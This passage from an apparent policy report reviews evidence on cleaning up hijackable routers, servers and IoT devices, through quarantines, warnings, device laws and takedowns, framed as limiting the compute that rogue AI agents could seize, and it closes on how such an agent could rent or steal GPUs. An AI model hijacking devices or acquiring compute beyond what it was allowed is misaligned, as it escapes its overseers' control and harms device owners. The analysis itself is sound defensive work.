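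The provider put customers with infected devices into a "walled garden", a restricted connection that reached only 41 approved websites. Customers who tried to open any other page saw a notice about the infection and how to remove it. They could restore their full connection at once by filling in a form about what they had done to remove the infection, but they lost this option if they were quarantined repeatedly.

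The researchers randomly assigned 123 infected customers to quarantine, an e-mail with the same advice, or no notice for 14 days. They counted a customer as clean only if the infection did not return in the following 21 days.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| E-mail only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

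The e-mail had no detectable effect. Quarantine raised the share of clean customers by 18 percentage points, but the groups were so small that the true effect could be anywhere from about 3 to 33 points.

The 74 percent in the group that was not notified is surprisingly high. This is partly because Mirai normally runs only in a device's temporary memory, so a restart removes it. But a restart leaves the weak password in place. When the researchers restarted vulnerable devices in a laboratory, most were reinfected within an hour, and a router was reinfected in under two minutes.

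Real customers' devices were reinfected much less often than the laboratory devices. Of 97 people whom the provider had quarantined in an earlier stage of the study, only five showed signs of infection again during the next five months. Many may have unplugged the device, since about 40 percent of quarantined customers told the provider they had disconnected something, compared with 7.5 percent of those who got only an e-mail. Unplugging can't explain why most untreated customers stayed clean too, and Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation.

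Malware that survives a restart should be harder to remove. *Am I Infected?* (2025), a study of a website where people can check their home devices, reviews the later evidence. It reports that owners of storage devices infected with QSnatch, which survives restarts, tended to remove it soon after being notified. But in another survey, only four of 17 people with infected devices completed every step of the clean-up.

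Quarantine has also worked for devices that were exposed but not necessarily infected. A provider tested it in a study of 1,688 customers whose equipment strangers could use to amplify flooding attacks. About 87 percent of the quarantined customers fixed the problem, compared with 76 percent of those who got only an e-mail and just over half of those who got nothing. E-mail did better here than it had against Mirai, though many of these devices go offline by themselves, which inflates all three figures.

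How much quarantine reduces the total number of infected devices depends on how many of them the provider knows about. When new infections arrive at a steady rate,

$$\text{devices infected at any time} = \text{new infections per day} \times \text{average days infected}$$

If average infection times fell as much as the medians did, from 66 hours to 26, quarantining every infected customer would cut total infection time by about 60 percent. But this provider relied on a daily list from Shadowserver, a non-profit that collects reports of abuse, and on a typical day the list contained about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could see. If the provider quarantined only that tenth, the total would fall by about 6 percent. Actual coverage was probably somewhat better, because an infection missing from one day's list could appear on the next.

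Providers have little reason to extend a quarantine programme. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, and some who ran a small business from home lost work. The provider pays for those calls, while most of the benefit goes to strangers the infected devices would have attacked. Some customers also had to be quarantined more than once, as Çetin, Altena and colleagues analysed 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers in seven months of 2017. Making providers liable could give them a stronger incentive, but Buterin did not propose this.

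### Warnings to the people who run servers

Server operators usually know more about security than households do. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in April 2014, tested how quickly they act. It let attackers read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory.

The Heartbleed bug received enormous news coverage, but many systems were left unpatched. Errata Security (2014) found about 600,000 vulnerable systems at first, about 300,000 a month later and 309,197 after two months. Patching had practically stopped after the first month.

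Three weeks after the announcement, researchers began e-mailing the people responsible for networks with vulnerable servers. They randomly divided these contacts into two groups and wrote to the second group nine days after the first. Eight days after the first e-mails, 39.5 percent of the first group had begun patching, compared with 26.8 percent of the second group, who had not yet been e-mailed.

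The second group caught up after it got the e-mail, and both groups reached about 57 percent within a few weeks. The experiment therefore shows that warnings speed up patching, but not how many of these contacts would eventually have patched without one. The measure was also lenient, because a contact responsible for a hundred servers counted as having begun to patch after fixing one.

The researchers had left out the hardest cases. About 56 percent of the vulnerable machines were embedded devices, meaning equipment with a small built-in computer, such as a router. Their owners probably had no patch to install at the time, so a warning would not have helped them.

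Many owners who patched remained partly exposed. Of the popular websites that were vulnerable two days after the announcement, 73 percent patched within a month, but only 10 percent replaced the certificates that prove a site's identity. Of those that did, 14 percent kept the same secret key, so an attacker who had already copied it could keep using it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 started with leaked login details, which patching does not cancel.

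A month also gives attackers plenty of time. On the networks the researchers monitored, the first attempt to exploit Heartbleed came less than 22 hours after the announcement. AI-driven worms like the one Guan and colleagues built could make slow patching even more dangerous.

Later experiments tried to improve the warnings. One campaign e-mailed thousands of organizations about exposed industrial equipment, gaps in firewalls, and servers open to abuse. Detailed messages sent directly to a network's registered contact worked best. But most recipients did nothing, many of the others fixed only some of their machines, and a second e-mail did not help.

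The same problem appeared with websites. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues used an experiment on more than 24,000 domains to study why the vast majority of systems stay unpatched after such campaigns. An earlier experiment had found that warnings did produce a long-term improvement, but only a marginal one, partly because many messages never reached anyone who could act. A trial with 581 hacked German websites was more encouraging. Owners who got a warning were more likely to clean up, and the sender and wording made little difference.

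A recipient's control over the machine matters more than how much they care about its security. *Make notifications great again* (2017) compared two ways of reporting a weakness in nameservers, which translate website names into network addresses. Writing to the companies that ran the servers worked slightly better than writing to their customers, who owned the website names. The customers should have cared more, but they had to persuade someone else to fix the weakness. Customers who rent managed servers would have the same difficulty responding to a hardening incentive.

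### The clean-up of time servers

The largest fall in exposure came from a campaign that relied mainly on internet providers and national computer emergency teams. In 2013, many of the time servers that computers use to set their clocks also answered a request called "monlist" with a list of up to 600 recent visitors. An attacker could send the request with a victim's address as the sender, and the server would flood the victim with a reply up to 4,670 times as large as the request. The attacker didn't have to hijack the server to do this.

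*Exit from Hell?* describes how its authors published instructions for fixing the weakness and sent lists of vulnerable addresses to hundreds of large providers and many emergency teams. The number of servers that answered monlist fell by 92 percent in ten weeks, from 1,651,199 in mid-December 2013 to 126,080. By June 2014 it had fallen further, to 87,463.

The campaign also had a rough comparison group. A much larger set of time servers had a milder weakness that the same change of settings would fix, but the researchers did not send out lists of servers that had only the milder one. This larger set, which included the servers with the severe weakness, shrank by 34 percent, from about 7.3 million to 4.8 million. Subtracting the severe cases from the peak and final counts leaves a fall of 18 percent, from 5.7 million to 4.7 million, which makes the contrast between the two groups greater.

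This contrast doesn't prove that the lists caused the difference. The severe weakness was also in the news because criminals were using it, and one attack in February 2014 reached 400 gigabits per second. *Exit from Hell?* acknowledges that causality is impossible to prove. It reports an impression that repeating the message helped, whereas the later campaign with thousands of organizations found no benefit from a second e-mail. Personal contact may explain these different results, because the researchers behind *Exit from Hell?* knew many people at the providers they approached.

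Providers themselves seem to be responsible for much of the drop in vulnerable servers. In 73 networks, more than a hundred vulnerable servers disappeared within a week and none came back. Hundreds of separate owners are unlikely to have acted at the same time, so these providers were probably blocking the traffic for everyone. The United States, where the researchers had better contacts, lost 97 percent of its vulnerable servers, compared with about 82 percent in the rest of the world and only about half in Taiwan.

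The fix was also unusually easy, because switching off monlist takes only a small settings change and the server still provides the correct time. A similar campaign against open DNS resolvers, servers that will look up website names for anyone, achieved far less. There were 33.9 million of them at the peak, and the number barely fell in the first year of publicity. Many were home routers, which are harder to update than professionally run servers.

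Attacks also shrank, but attackers partly made up for the lost servers. The average number of packets that hit each victim fell about tenfold between January and mid-February 2014. Each remaining server sent about ten times as many packets as before, and the number of victims kept rising until April. These figures come from the vulnerable servers' own visitor lists, so they became less complete as servers closed.

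The clean-up did not permanently end attacks that bounce traffic off other people's servers. Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) recorded a large increase in them in 2025. Attackers can use several other services in the same way, so closing one has only a limited effect on the total.

### National campaigns

Several governments have tried to clean infected computers nationwide. The best comparison of these efforts comes from Conficker, a worm that spread through Windows computers from 2008. Defenders took over the addresses the worm used to receive orders, which let researchers count infected computers in 62 countries for about six years.

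Infections peaked around the end of 2010 and then declined almost everywhere. The number fell by 37 percent a year in the median country, about 23 percent in slow countries and more than 50 percent in the fastest. Infections in the seven countries with national anti-botnet programmes, which included Germany, Japan and Australia, did not fall detectably faster than elsewhere. A difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about half the time.

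With only seven such countries, the comparison could easily miss a modest benefit. Internet providers may also have ignored Conficker because its creators could no longer control it. That would have been a mistake, since a computer that still has an old worm is probably vulnerable to newer ones. Depending on how the researchers matched addresses, between 6 and 15 percent of those with Gameover Zeus, malware that criminals were using to steal from bank accounts, also had Conficker.

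The 37 percent figure shows the risk of judging a programme without a comparison group. Owners replace old computers and reinstall software for their own reasons, so a programme can report a large fall in infections that would have happened anyway.

Japan has gone further than most countries in looking for insecure devices. Its NOTICE programme began in February 2019, after a change in the law allowed the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) to try logging in to other people's devices. NICT tries several hundred simple or factory-set combinations of user name and password. If one works, NICT tells the internet provider, which warns the owner.

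*The Achievements of the NOTICE Project over the Past Five Years* (Eto and Kasama, 2025) reports that monthly detections through two older login methods fell from 2,005 in December 2020 to 1,365 in December 2023, a drop of 32 percent, or about 12 percent a year. There was no comparison group, and the starting month was the peak, which makes the fall look larger. But new insecure devices came online throughout, so owners must have fixed or removed more devices than the net drop shows.

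More recent totals come from Eto (衛藤, 2025), in *IoT 機器調査から見える技術基準適合機器のセキュリティ対応状況*, a presentation to a government committee. The April 2025 scans covered about 125 million addresses:

| What NICT counted in April 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Devices with easily guessed passwords | 14,667 |
| Devices with serious flaws in their built-in software | 4,119 |
| Devices that could amplify flooding attacks | 15,783 |
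| Devices apparently infected with Mirai, on the worst day | 1,011 |

The newer count of 14,667 includes devices with a web login page, so it does not mean that passwords got ten times worse after 2023. To keep out rivals, Mirai closes the Telnet login of each device it takes over. *パスワード設定不備の IoT 機器における悪用リスクの実態解明* explains that the insecure devices NOTICE finds are therefore probably not yet infected with Mirai, so subtracting the infected devices from the insecure ones would not show how many are safe. Exposure could even appear to fall because attackers had taken over more devices.

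Infection counts that track only one kind of malware have a similar weakness, because they can fall to zero while the total number of hijacked devices stays the same. NOTICE counts Mirai infections, but in 2025 NICT saw other malware overtake Mirai on such devices worldwide. JPCERT/CC's *TSUBAME Report Overflow (Jan-Mar 2026)* (2026) reports the same shift among devices in Japan that were scanning for victims through Telnet. By March 2026, only about 30 percent of these devices looked like Mirai infections, and the rest had also been hijacked.

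People often overlook or dismiss the warnings. *IoT は増え続けるのに、なぜセキュリティは追いつかないのか* (Takashima 高嶋, 2026) describes a test in which people read through a set of e-mails that included a NOTICE warning. It caught the attention of only 5 percent. Just under half of the others had noticed it at all, and 89 percent of those took it for spam or thought it had nothing to do with them. Only about one in ten participants noticed the warning and did not dismiss it.

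Internet providers told NICT that companies respond quickly but households are hard to reach. People don't expect their own devices to be insecure, and they can't do much if the warning doesn't identify the device. Providers also see no point in warning customers about a device that has no fix.

NOTICE got much better results when a company fixed many devices at once. In May 2024 it found 13,939 vulnerable D-Link routers built into the walls of Japanese apartments. The buildings' internet provider then blocked access to the routers from the internet, and the number of vulnerable routers found fell to 1,295 in June. That count hardly changed over the next two months, and a longer series in Takashima's slides stays low for about a year before falling further.

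After warnings about a Japanese mobile router, the number of exposed devices fell from 616 to 407 in three months. That is a 34 percent drop, compared with 91 percent in one month for the apartment routers. The products differ and there were no control groups, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a large gap makes sense, because the apartment routers' provider needed no help from the tenants.

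A manufacturer's update reduced infection as well as exposure. When a Japanese router maker distributed corrected software and NOTICE began sending warnings, the average number of its routers trying to spread malware fell from about 6,000 to 2,000 within weeks. Again, there was no comparison group, and the two measures started at about the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### Rules for manufacturers

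Japan also offers the best available evidence on banning insecure passwords. Rules adopted in 2019 require new routers, cameras and similar devices to control access to their settings and to accept software updates. Manufacturers must also give each device its own password or prompt the buyer to change a shared default password.

Eto found that 83 to 96 percent of the devices with weak passwords were models released by 2019. By December 2025, according to Takashima, fewer than 10 percent were newer models. This is evidence that the rules work, as Takashima claims, only if newer devices make up a larger share of all devices in use than of those with weak passwords. If they made up 40 percent of all devices and 10 percent of those with weak passwords, a newer device would be only a sixth as likely as an older one to have a weak password. If they made up just 10 percent of both, newer and older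 devices would be equally likely to have weak passwords, and the figures would show no benefit.

Newer models probably make up much more than 10 percent after six years, so the rules have probably helped, but they have gaps. Of the 57 newer models that NICT had found with weak passwords by January 2025, 45 were officially certified. Some let the buyer postpone changing the password, and others accepted a short, simple replacement. The ministry is now working on stricter requirements.

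California's SB 327, in force since January 2020, requires connected devices to have reasonable security features. A device that allows logins from outside the home network meets this requirement if it has a unique password or makes the user change the password at first use. A British law in force since April 2024 bans shared default passwords and requires that buyers be told how long they will receive security updates.

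It is uncertain how many hijackings either law has prevented. California's law, like Europe's liability directive, is hard to study because manufacturers tend to sell the same models elsewhere. A useful test would compare the share of devices with weak passwords among models released just before and just after a deadline, and count how many of each are in use. Researchers would also have to count infections, since attackers may switch from passwords to software flaws.

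Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From December 2027, when the Act's main requirements take effect, new products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale, and manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years.

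Nobody can yet evaluate those main requirements. The reporting duty may help defenders react sooner, but a report does not secure devices until somebody acts on it. The requirement to provide updates looks more promising, because the number of infected routers in Japan fell by two-thirds after the manufacturer issued corrected software. Most of the act's requirements do not cover products already on the market, so its effect across all devices in use will be gradual.

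### Patching orders and court-authorized removal

A government can order its own agencies to patch. A 2021 directive to US civilian agencies set up a public list of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and normally gave agencies two weeks to fix each newly discovered one. Such an order is much easier to enforce in an agency, where managers can check whether staff have obeyed, than among millions of households.

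The effect on break-ins is harder to establish than the effect on patching times. Federal agencies attract different attackers from most companies, so comparing them directly could mislead. Two weeks is also slow if attackers start within a day, as they did with Heartbleed. The order should still give later attackers less time to get in.

Police can also remove malware without waiting for the owner to do it. In early 2022, the US government and two manufacturers told owners how to remove Cyclops Blink, malware that Russian military intelligence had put on firewalls and routers. Owners cleaned thousands of devices, but in mid-March most of the originally infected devices still had the malware. The FBI then got a court's permission to remove it from the firewalls that controlled the botnet, and to close the openings its operators used to reach them.

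The FBI used a similar approach in December 2023 against a botnet of several hundred American routers that Chinese state hackers were using to hide their traffic. It deleted the malware and blocked the routers' connection to the rest of the botnet. But many of the routers no longer received security updates, and restarting one would undo the block and leave it open to reinfection. Such an operation can cut infections within days but leave almost as many routers vulnerable as before. How long the benefit lasts depends on whether owners replace their routers and how quickly attackers return.

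### What a liability rule could aim for

Measures that a provider or manufacturer carried out mostly worked better than appeals to owners. The comparisons below vary a lot in quality, and only the first three come from randomized experiments.

| Measure | Who had to act | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail about Mirai | Households | Untreated customers | No detectable effect |
| E-mail about Heartbleed | Network staff | Contacts who had not yet received it | 13 points more had begun patching after eight days |
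| Quarantine for Mirai | Households, under pressure from the provider | Untreated customers | 18 points more were clean after 14 days |
| Lists of vulnerable time servers | Mostly providers and server staff | Servers with only a milder weakness | Exposure fell 92%, against 18% |
| Blocking access to apartment routers | One provider | The month before | Exposure fell 91% |
| Corrected router software, with warnings | Manufacturer and owners | The weeks before | Infection fell about 67% |
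| National programmes during Conficker | Providers and households | Other countries | No detectable effect on infection |

The Conficker result shows that involving providers is not enough if they have no reason to act. Quarantine shows that households can fix the problem, often by unplugging a device, when they lose something immediately and know why. A remote threat of a lawsuit provides neither the immediate loss nor the explanation, so liability for catastrophes alone is unlikely to reduce the number of hijackable home devices by more than a tenth.

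A rule that made providers or manufacturers act could reasonably aim for a larger reduction in exposure. Suppose half of all hijackable devices have a weakness that such a company can detect and fix or block. If the companies dealt with 80 percent of these devices, a rate between the results for corrected software and for blocking, exposure would fall by 40 percent. Infection would probably fall by less, because attackers could look harder for the remaining devices. The one-half share is a guess, and it would be much lower for TV boxes that come with malware already installed.

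The same approach might work for the open model servers that criminals' agents already look for. In scans by Xu and colleagues, ten companies accounted for about 47 percent of the exposure. If those companies blocked outside access by default and matched the 91 percent drop for apartment routers, total exposure would fall by about 43 percent, which would still leave more than 7,000 servers open on a typical day. Some customers would also turn outside access back on to use their servers from elsewhere.

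Even the most successful programmes left some devices unsecured. More than 87,000 servers were still vulnerable after six months of the time-server campaign, and the number of unsecured apartment routers stayed near 1,300 after the first big drop.

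## Why insecure equipment stays in use

The bans on default passwords, Europe's new liability rules and most of the Cyber Resilience Act apply only to new products. The routers and cameras people already own don't change until someone updates or replaces them, so the effect of these rules depends on how long people keep old equipment.

### How quickly old devices disappear

Suppose that people replace their old devices at a steady rate, and that half are gone after *H* years. If *S₀* devices are in use when a rule begins, the number left after *t* years is

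$$S_0 \times 2^{-t/H}$$

Take a country where the total number of devices stays constant and 30 percent are vulnerable. A new rule cuts the vulnerable share of new devices from 30 to 3 percent, and *H* is five years. After three years, about 66 percent of the old devices are still in use and new ones have replaced the other 34 percent. The vulnerable share of all devices is then

$$0.66 \times 30\% + 0.34 \times 3\% \approx 21\%$$

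A rule that makes new products ten times safer has therefore removed less than a third of the vulnerable devices. A perfect rule, with no vulnerable new devices at all, would have brought the share down to only 20 percent. Faster replacement makes much more difference:

| Time to replace half the old devices | Vulnerable after 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16.5% | 11.5% | 5.7% |
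| 5 years | 20.8% | 16.5% | 9.8% |
| 10 years | 24.9% | 22.1% | 16.5% |

AI improves much faster than this. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. If the trend continues, time horizons will double about ten times in three years, which is about a thousandfold increase.

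A thousandfold longer time horizon would not make an agent a thousand times better at hijacking routers, because greater capability doesn't help it break into a router whose factory password it already knows. But the formula holds only if devices that were safe when they left the factory stay safe, and a more capable AI may find a flaw in one two years later. If such discoveries raised the vulnerable share of the newer devices from 3 to 15 percent, 25 percent of all devices would be vulnerable after three years, instead of 21 percent.

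Good figures for *H* are hard to find because nobody records when a household throws its router away, but repeated counts of insecure devices allow an indirect estimate. In Japan's NOTICE programme, detections through two older login methods fell by 32 percent in three years, which corresponds to an *H* of 5.4 years. The figure for the original devices would be somewhat lower, since new ones kept coming online. Conficker worm infections fell much faster, by 37 percent a year in the median country, which gives an *H* of 1.5 years. This is perhaps because reinstalling Windows removes the worm, while a camera with a weak password can work for years untouched.

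Assuming that insecure devices disappear at a steady rate probably underestimates how long the last ones stay in use. After the Heartbleed flaw became public, the number of vulnerable systems halved in a month and then stopped falling. Attentive owners fix or replace their devices first, so those that remain are increasingly the ones that everyone has forgotten.

### When the updates stop

An end-of-life device is one whose maker no longer issues security updates. It may work perfectly well otherwise, so its owner has no obvious reason to replace it. If makers support each device for *L* years after its sale, and people replace devices at the steady rate above, the long-run share of devices past their support is

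$$2^{-L/H}$$

With five years of support and an *H* of five years, half of all devices in use are past support. Ten years of support would reduce this to a quarter, and three years would raise it to 66 percent. If the maker counts support from launch, the real share would be higher for models that stay on sale for a long time.

Buyers often can't find out how long support will last. In 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission looked up 184 connected products on the makers' websites and found no end date for updates for about 89 percent of them.

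Updates also have no effect until they are installed. In a 2024 survey by Broadband Genie, a British price-comparison site, 89 percent of respondents said they had never updated their router's software. Some routers update automatically without notifying their owners, so the share running old software was probably lower. Still, the survey suggests that few households will install updates if manufacturers leave it to them.

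Companies have a similar problem with equipment they have lost track of. Larry Pesce of the security company Finite State told Smith (2026, *Finite State's Larry Pesce*) that most organizations have spent ten years building good inventories of their laptops and servers, but very few have done so for their network equipment. A router gets attention when somebody installs it and again when it breaks. This is one expert's impression rather than a survey, but it fits the finding that at most 2.9 percent of Ollama servers with known flaws moved to a safe version.

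### Botnets made of old routers

The FBI's May 2025 warning, *Cyber Criminal Proxy Services Exploiting End of Life Routers*, describes criminals who used malware called TheMoon to hijack old routers and turn them into proxies. TheMoon needs no password to infect a router, which may then receive orders to look for other vulnerable routers. The warning singles out routers from 2010 or earlier, which were then at least 15 years old. If *H* is five years, an eighth of the routers in a generation are still running at that age.

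At the same time, American authorities seized the websites of AnyProxy and 5Socks, which had taken in $46 million by selling access to hijacked routers. Prosecutors indicted three Russians and a Kazakhstani, none of whom had been arrested. The services had operated since 2004, according to breached.company. Most owners must have replaced their routers several times in those two decades, but enough neglected old ones always remained to sustain the business.

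The FBI advised owners to replace end-of-life routers, but seizing a website does not remove any of them from use. By March 2026, another group was hijacking routers of a similar age. Its malware, AryStinger, targets routers with chips common from 2012 to 2015 and gets in through two flaws made public in 2013 and 2016. Paganini (2026) reports in *4,300+ Outdated Routers Hijacked in Stealthy Spy Infrastructure by AryStinger malware* that this hardware has had no updates since those years. Researchers at the Chinese security company QiAnXin counted at least 4,300 infected routers.

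AryStinger's operators use the routers to look for weaknesses in other networks and to hide where their own traffic comes from. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the router version of the malware is small because the old hardware can't run anything bigger. An AI agent could use such a router for the same purposes.

One model, D-Link's DIR-850L, accounts for about 75 percent of the routers infected by AryStinger. Karas (2026), in *Konieczna wymiana routerów. Nowy botnet atakuje urządzenia D-Link*, also reports that an earlier botnet, AVrecon, targeted the same model before a security team disrupted it in 2023. Replacing the 3,200 or so infected DIR-850Ls at $80 each would cost about $260,000, which is very little for a national government. Finding their owners would be harder, and AryStinger could then infect other DIR-850Ls still in use.

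Equipment can also stay insecure when a fix exists. A second version of AryStinger attacks QNAP storage devices through a flaw that the company had patched five months earlier. ThaiCERT's *Operation WrtHug Targets Over 50,000 ASUS Routers to Build a Global Botnet* describes a larger campaign that used flaws ASUS had already patched. ASUS advised installing the patches or removing the routers that were too old.

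Settings can be as outdated as software. *Russian State-Backed Hackers Target Vulnerable Routers in Critical Infrastructure, Agencies Warn* (Bosch, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agencies from several countries urged organizations to secure their routers against a campaign by Russian government hackers. The hackers' targets included critical infrastructure, whose operators have professional staff and a strong reason to take care. Much of the agencies' advice is basic, such as removing default passwords and retiring old versions of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. These versions send their password unencrypted, so a router that still accepts them is insecure even if it runs the latest software.

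### The MikroTik hijackings

In September 2026, attackers took over routers that their maker, the Latvian company MikroTik, still supported. MikroTik released patches on September 3. The attacks had begun at least a day earlier, according to *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team. CERT Polska confirmed that the patches stopped the attacks it had seen.

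MikroTik did several things that the maker of an abandoned router would not do. It patched an older version of its software as well as the current one, and for the first time sent phone alerts to customers who had its app. The update also checks a router for some known signs of tampering and disables suspicious settings. CERT Polska warns that a clean result does not prove the router is safe, and advises owners to reset any router that shows signs of a break-in.

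The attackers needed a router that accepted remote logins from the internet through a service called SSH. On September 5, Shadowserver counted more than 122,500 MikroTik devices that did, though some already had the patch. ThaiCERT's *Attacks Detected Exploiting MikroTik Router Vulnerabilities to Gain Unauthenticated System Control* (2026) points out that MikroTik's default firewall settings block such logins, so home users who had kept them were safe even without the patch. These settings protected people who had never heard of the flaw, even before anyone had discovered it.

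### Flaws that AI finds

CERT Polska used two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5-cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, to look for flaws in MikroTik's software. The models set up test machines, compared versions of the software and wrote scripts to check whether a suspected flaw was real. People chose where to look and verified every result, and the team says this remained the most laborious part. Even so, CERT Polska found several serious flaws in software whose source code MikroTik does not publish, so an old product with unpublished source code is no longer safe just because few people would bother to study it.

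What such discoveries do to security depends on whether anyone will fix them. For a device whose maker still supports it,

$$\text{known flaws open at any time} = \text{flaws found per year} \times \text{years until the fix is installed}$$

Suppose people find four flaws a year in a router's software, and each fix takes an average of three months to reach the router. On average, one known flaw is then unfixed at any time. If AI raises the number of discoveries to 40 a year, fixes have to arrive within about nine days to keep that average at one. Software has a limited number of flaws, though, so finding and fixing them quickly could make a supported router much safer in the long run.

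Flaws found in an abandoned router are never fixed, so at 40 discoveries a year it would have 120 open flaws after three years. Most of those would hardly matter, since an attacker needs only one. Finding more flaws with AI therefore adds little to the danger from a model like the DIR-850L, which criminals can already hijack through a flaw from the last decade. It adds more to the danger from abandoned devices that have been safe until now because nobody had found a usable flaw in them.

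AI can also help with repairs. A model that finds a flaw can often suggest a fix and test it, and CERT Polska's research alerted MikroTik to flaws it might otherwise have learned about from an attack. But there is stronger public evidence that AI speeds up finding flaws than that it speeds up fixing them, and a fix still has to be installed on the device.

Patches also help attackers, because anyone can compare the new software with the old to see what changed. Attackers had combined two flaws in MikroTik's software, one of which CERT Polska had not reported. The team's *MikroTrick* (2026) describes how it identified that flaw within an hour by studying the patch and logs that users had posted. An attacker could do the same, and the result could be especially useful against an end-of-life model that shares code with a supported one but won't get the patch.

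### The race to patch PHP

The programming language PHP runs on the servers of about 70 percent of websites. In 2024 researchers found several bugs in it that looked worrying but that nobody could exploit. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, explains that the bugs therefore went unfixed. Some of the faulty code was more than ten years old.

In early August 2026, the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to take over servers through these flaws, later known as PHP2Shell. A small group then spent about ten weeks fixing them in secret. The fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The group planned to publish the details on October 22, but they leaked on October 20, and Calif accidentally released a video of its own attack. PHP issued the patch on October 21.

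One of the decoy servers Amazon runs to observe attacks recorded an attempt to use PHP2Shell on October 17, four days before the patch came out (Tsai, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). The decoys described in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) received a suspicious request about 16 hours before the patch. Even an owner who installed the patch immediately would have been exposed for those four days to whoever was behind the October 17 attempt. Many owners took their websites offline while they waited for the patch.

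Once the patch was out, the owner's speed mattered more. A researcher took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server set up with $2,000 in Bitcoin as bait. *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) describes securing more than 300 websites in 24 hours. The post promotes the tool that did it, but it plausibly explains that the tool already had a list of each server's PHP version and could install the new version automatically. An owner without such a list would have spent much of the day making one.

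The flaws affected PHP versions back to 5.4, released in 2012. The updates covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5. For 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, the PHP project published corrected source code, which owners have to build into a working program themselves or get ready-built from a supplier. It published no fix for older versions. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers run outdated versions. Unlike an old router, an old server can usually run newer software, but its website may stop working until a programmer adapts it.

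Reports differ on how much damage followed. Arghire describes "mass activity" soon after the patch, while SC Media UK titled its report *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Both can be right if many attackers tried and few got in. OffSeq's decoys recorded attempts from only nine addresses in the first 48 hours. The most serious case came to light a week after the patch, when Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had taken over 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries.

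By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle this, because the alarm led people to patch or disconnect their servers, and because skilled intruders try not to be noticed. The episode does show that owners can secure many machines within days if there is a fix, a deadline and a lot of publicity. Few of the flaws that AI finds in the next few years will get that much attention. The Hacker News soon warned of another PHP flaw that had no patch yet.

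### Getting old devices out of use

A government that doesn't want to wait for people to replace their equipment has four main options. They differ most in whether they help with devices people already own.

| Remedy | Helps with devices already in use? | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for replacements | Yes | Months | Expensive unless it targets vulnerable models |
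| Blocking by internet providers | Yes | Days to weeks | Does not stop malware already inside the home |
| Longer mandatory support | Usually not | Years | Makers may close, and owners may not install updates |
| Third-party firmware | Some models | Varies | Few owners can install it |

A general subsidy for replacing routers wastes most of its money on devices that are not vulnerable. Suppose the country in the first example has 100 million routers and wants to cut *H* from five years to three. Over three years, people would have to buy about 28 million extra routers, and at the end about 4.3 million fewer would be vulnerable. At $80 per router, that is roughly $500 for each vulnerable one removed. A scheme that replaced only models with known, unfixable flaws would cost $80 per router, plus the cost of finding them. It should require owners to hand in their old routers, which they might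 otherwise give to relatives who would keep using them.

Internet providers could run such a scheme most easily where they supply the router themselves, because they know which model each customer has and can post a new one. Owner liability would work more slowly, because a household with only 50 cents a year at stake would probably keep its old router until it broke.

Blocking remote access cut the exposure of Japan's apartment routers by 91 percent without anyone replacing or updating them. MikroTik's default firewall settings work the same way. Blocking suits end-of-life devices well because it doesn't need the maker's help. It does little against preloaded TV boxes or an attacker who is already on the home network. It can also cut off remote access that a customer wants, so providers would need a simple way to grant exceptions.

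The Cyber Resilience Act will require more than its usual five years of updates for products that people can be expected to use longer. If makers supported routers for ten years instead of five, the share of routers in use that are past support would eventually fall from a half to a quarter. But this would have no effect for the first five years, because makers would have supported the new routers for that long anyway. Requiring makers to resume updates for products they have already sold would help sooner, but makers would object that their prices didn't account for the cost.

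Support costs little per device while many devices remain in use. But at the earlier example's $2 million per update, a maker with fewer than 25,000 routers still in use would spend less by giving every owner a new $80 router. A support law could let makers replace devices instead of updating them, which would also address hardware too weak to run modern security software.

**Third-party firmware.** Firmware is the software built into a device. Volunteers maintain free replacements such as OpenWrt, which can keep a router secure for years after its maker stops updating it. But these replacements support only some models, many old routers have too little memory to run them, and a mistake during installation can leave the router unusable. Third-party firmware therefore helps enthusiasts far more than the average household.

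AI could make the volunteers' work easier, since a model that can find flaws in a maker's software could presumably also help repair it. But many routers accept automatic updates only if they carry the maker's digital signature, so even a perfect patch from a volunteer may never reach them. A law could require a maker that ends support to hand its signing key and update servers to a trusted organization, such as a national emergency team. That organization would have to guard the key carefully, because anyone who stole it could install malware on every router of that model at once.

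## Compute that agents can get without hijacking devices

An agent that loses a hijacked GPU server may still be able to rent GPUs, use a stolen account, buy hardware, or work on machines it already has permission to use. If one of these compute channels is cheap and poorly guarded, securing every router and exposed server would do little more than delay the agent while it switches.

### What it costs to rent a GPU

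Cloud companies rent out servers in their own data centres. Peer-to-peer markets such as Akash and Vast.ai connect customers with independent owners of spare GPUs. Either way, the customer can install an open-weight model, so an agent can use a rented GPU just as it would a hijacked one.

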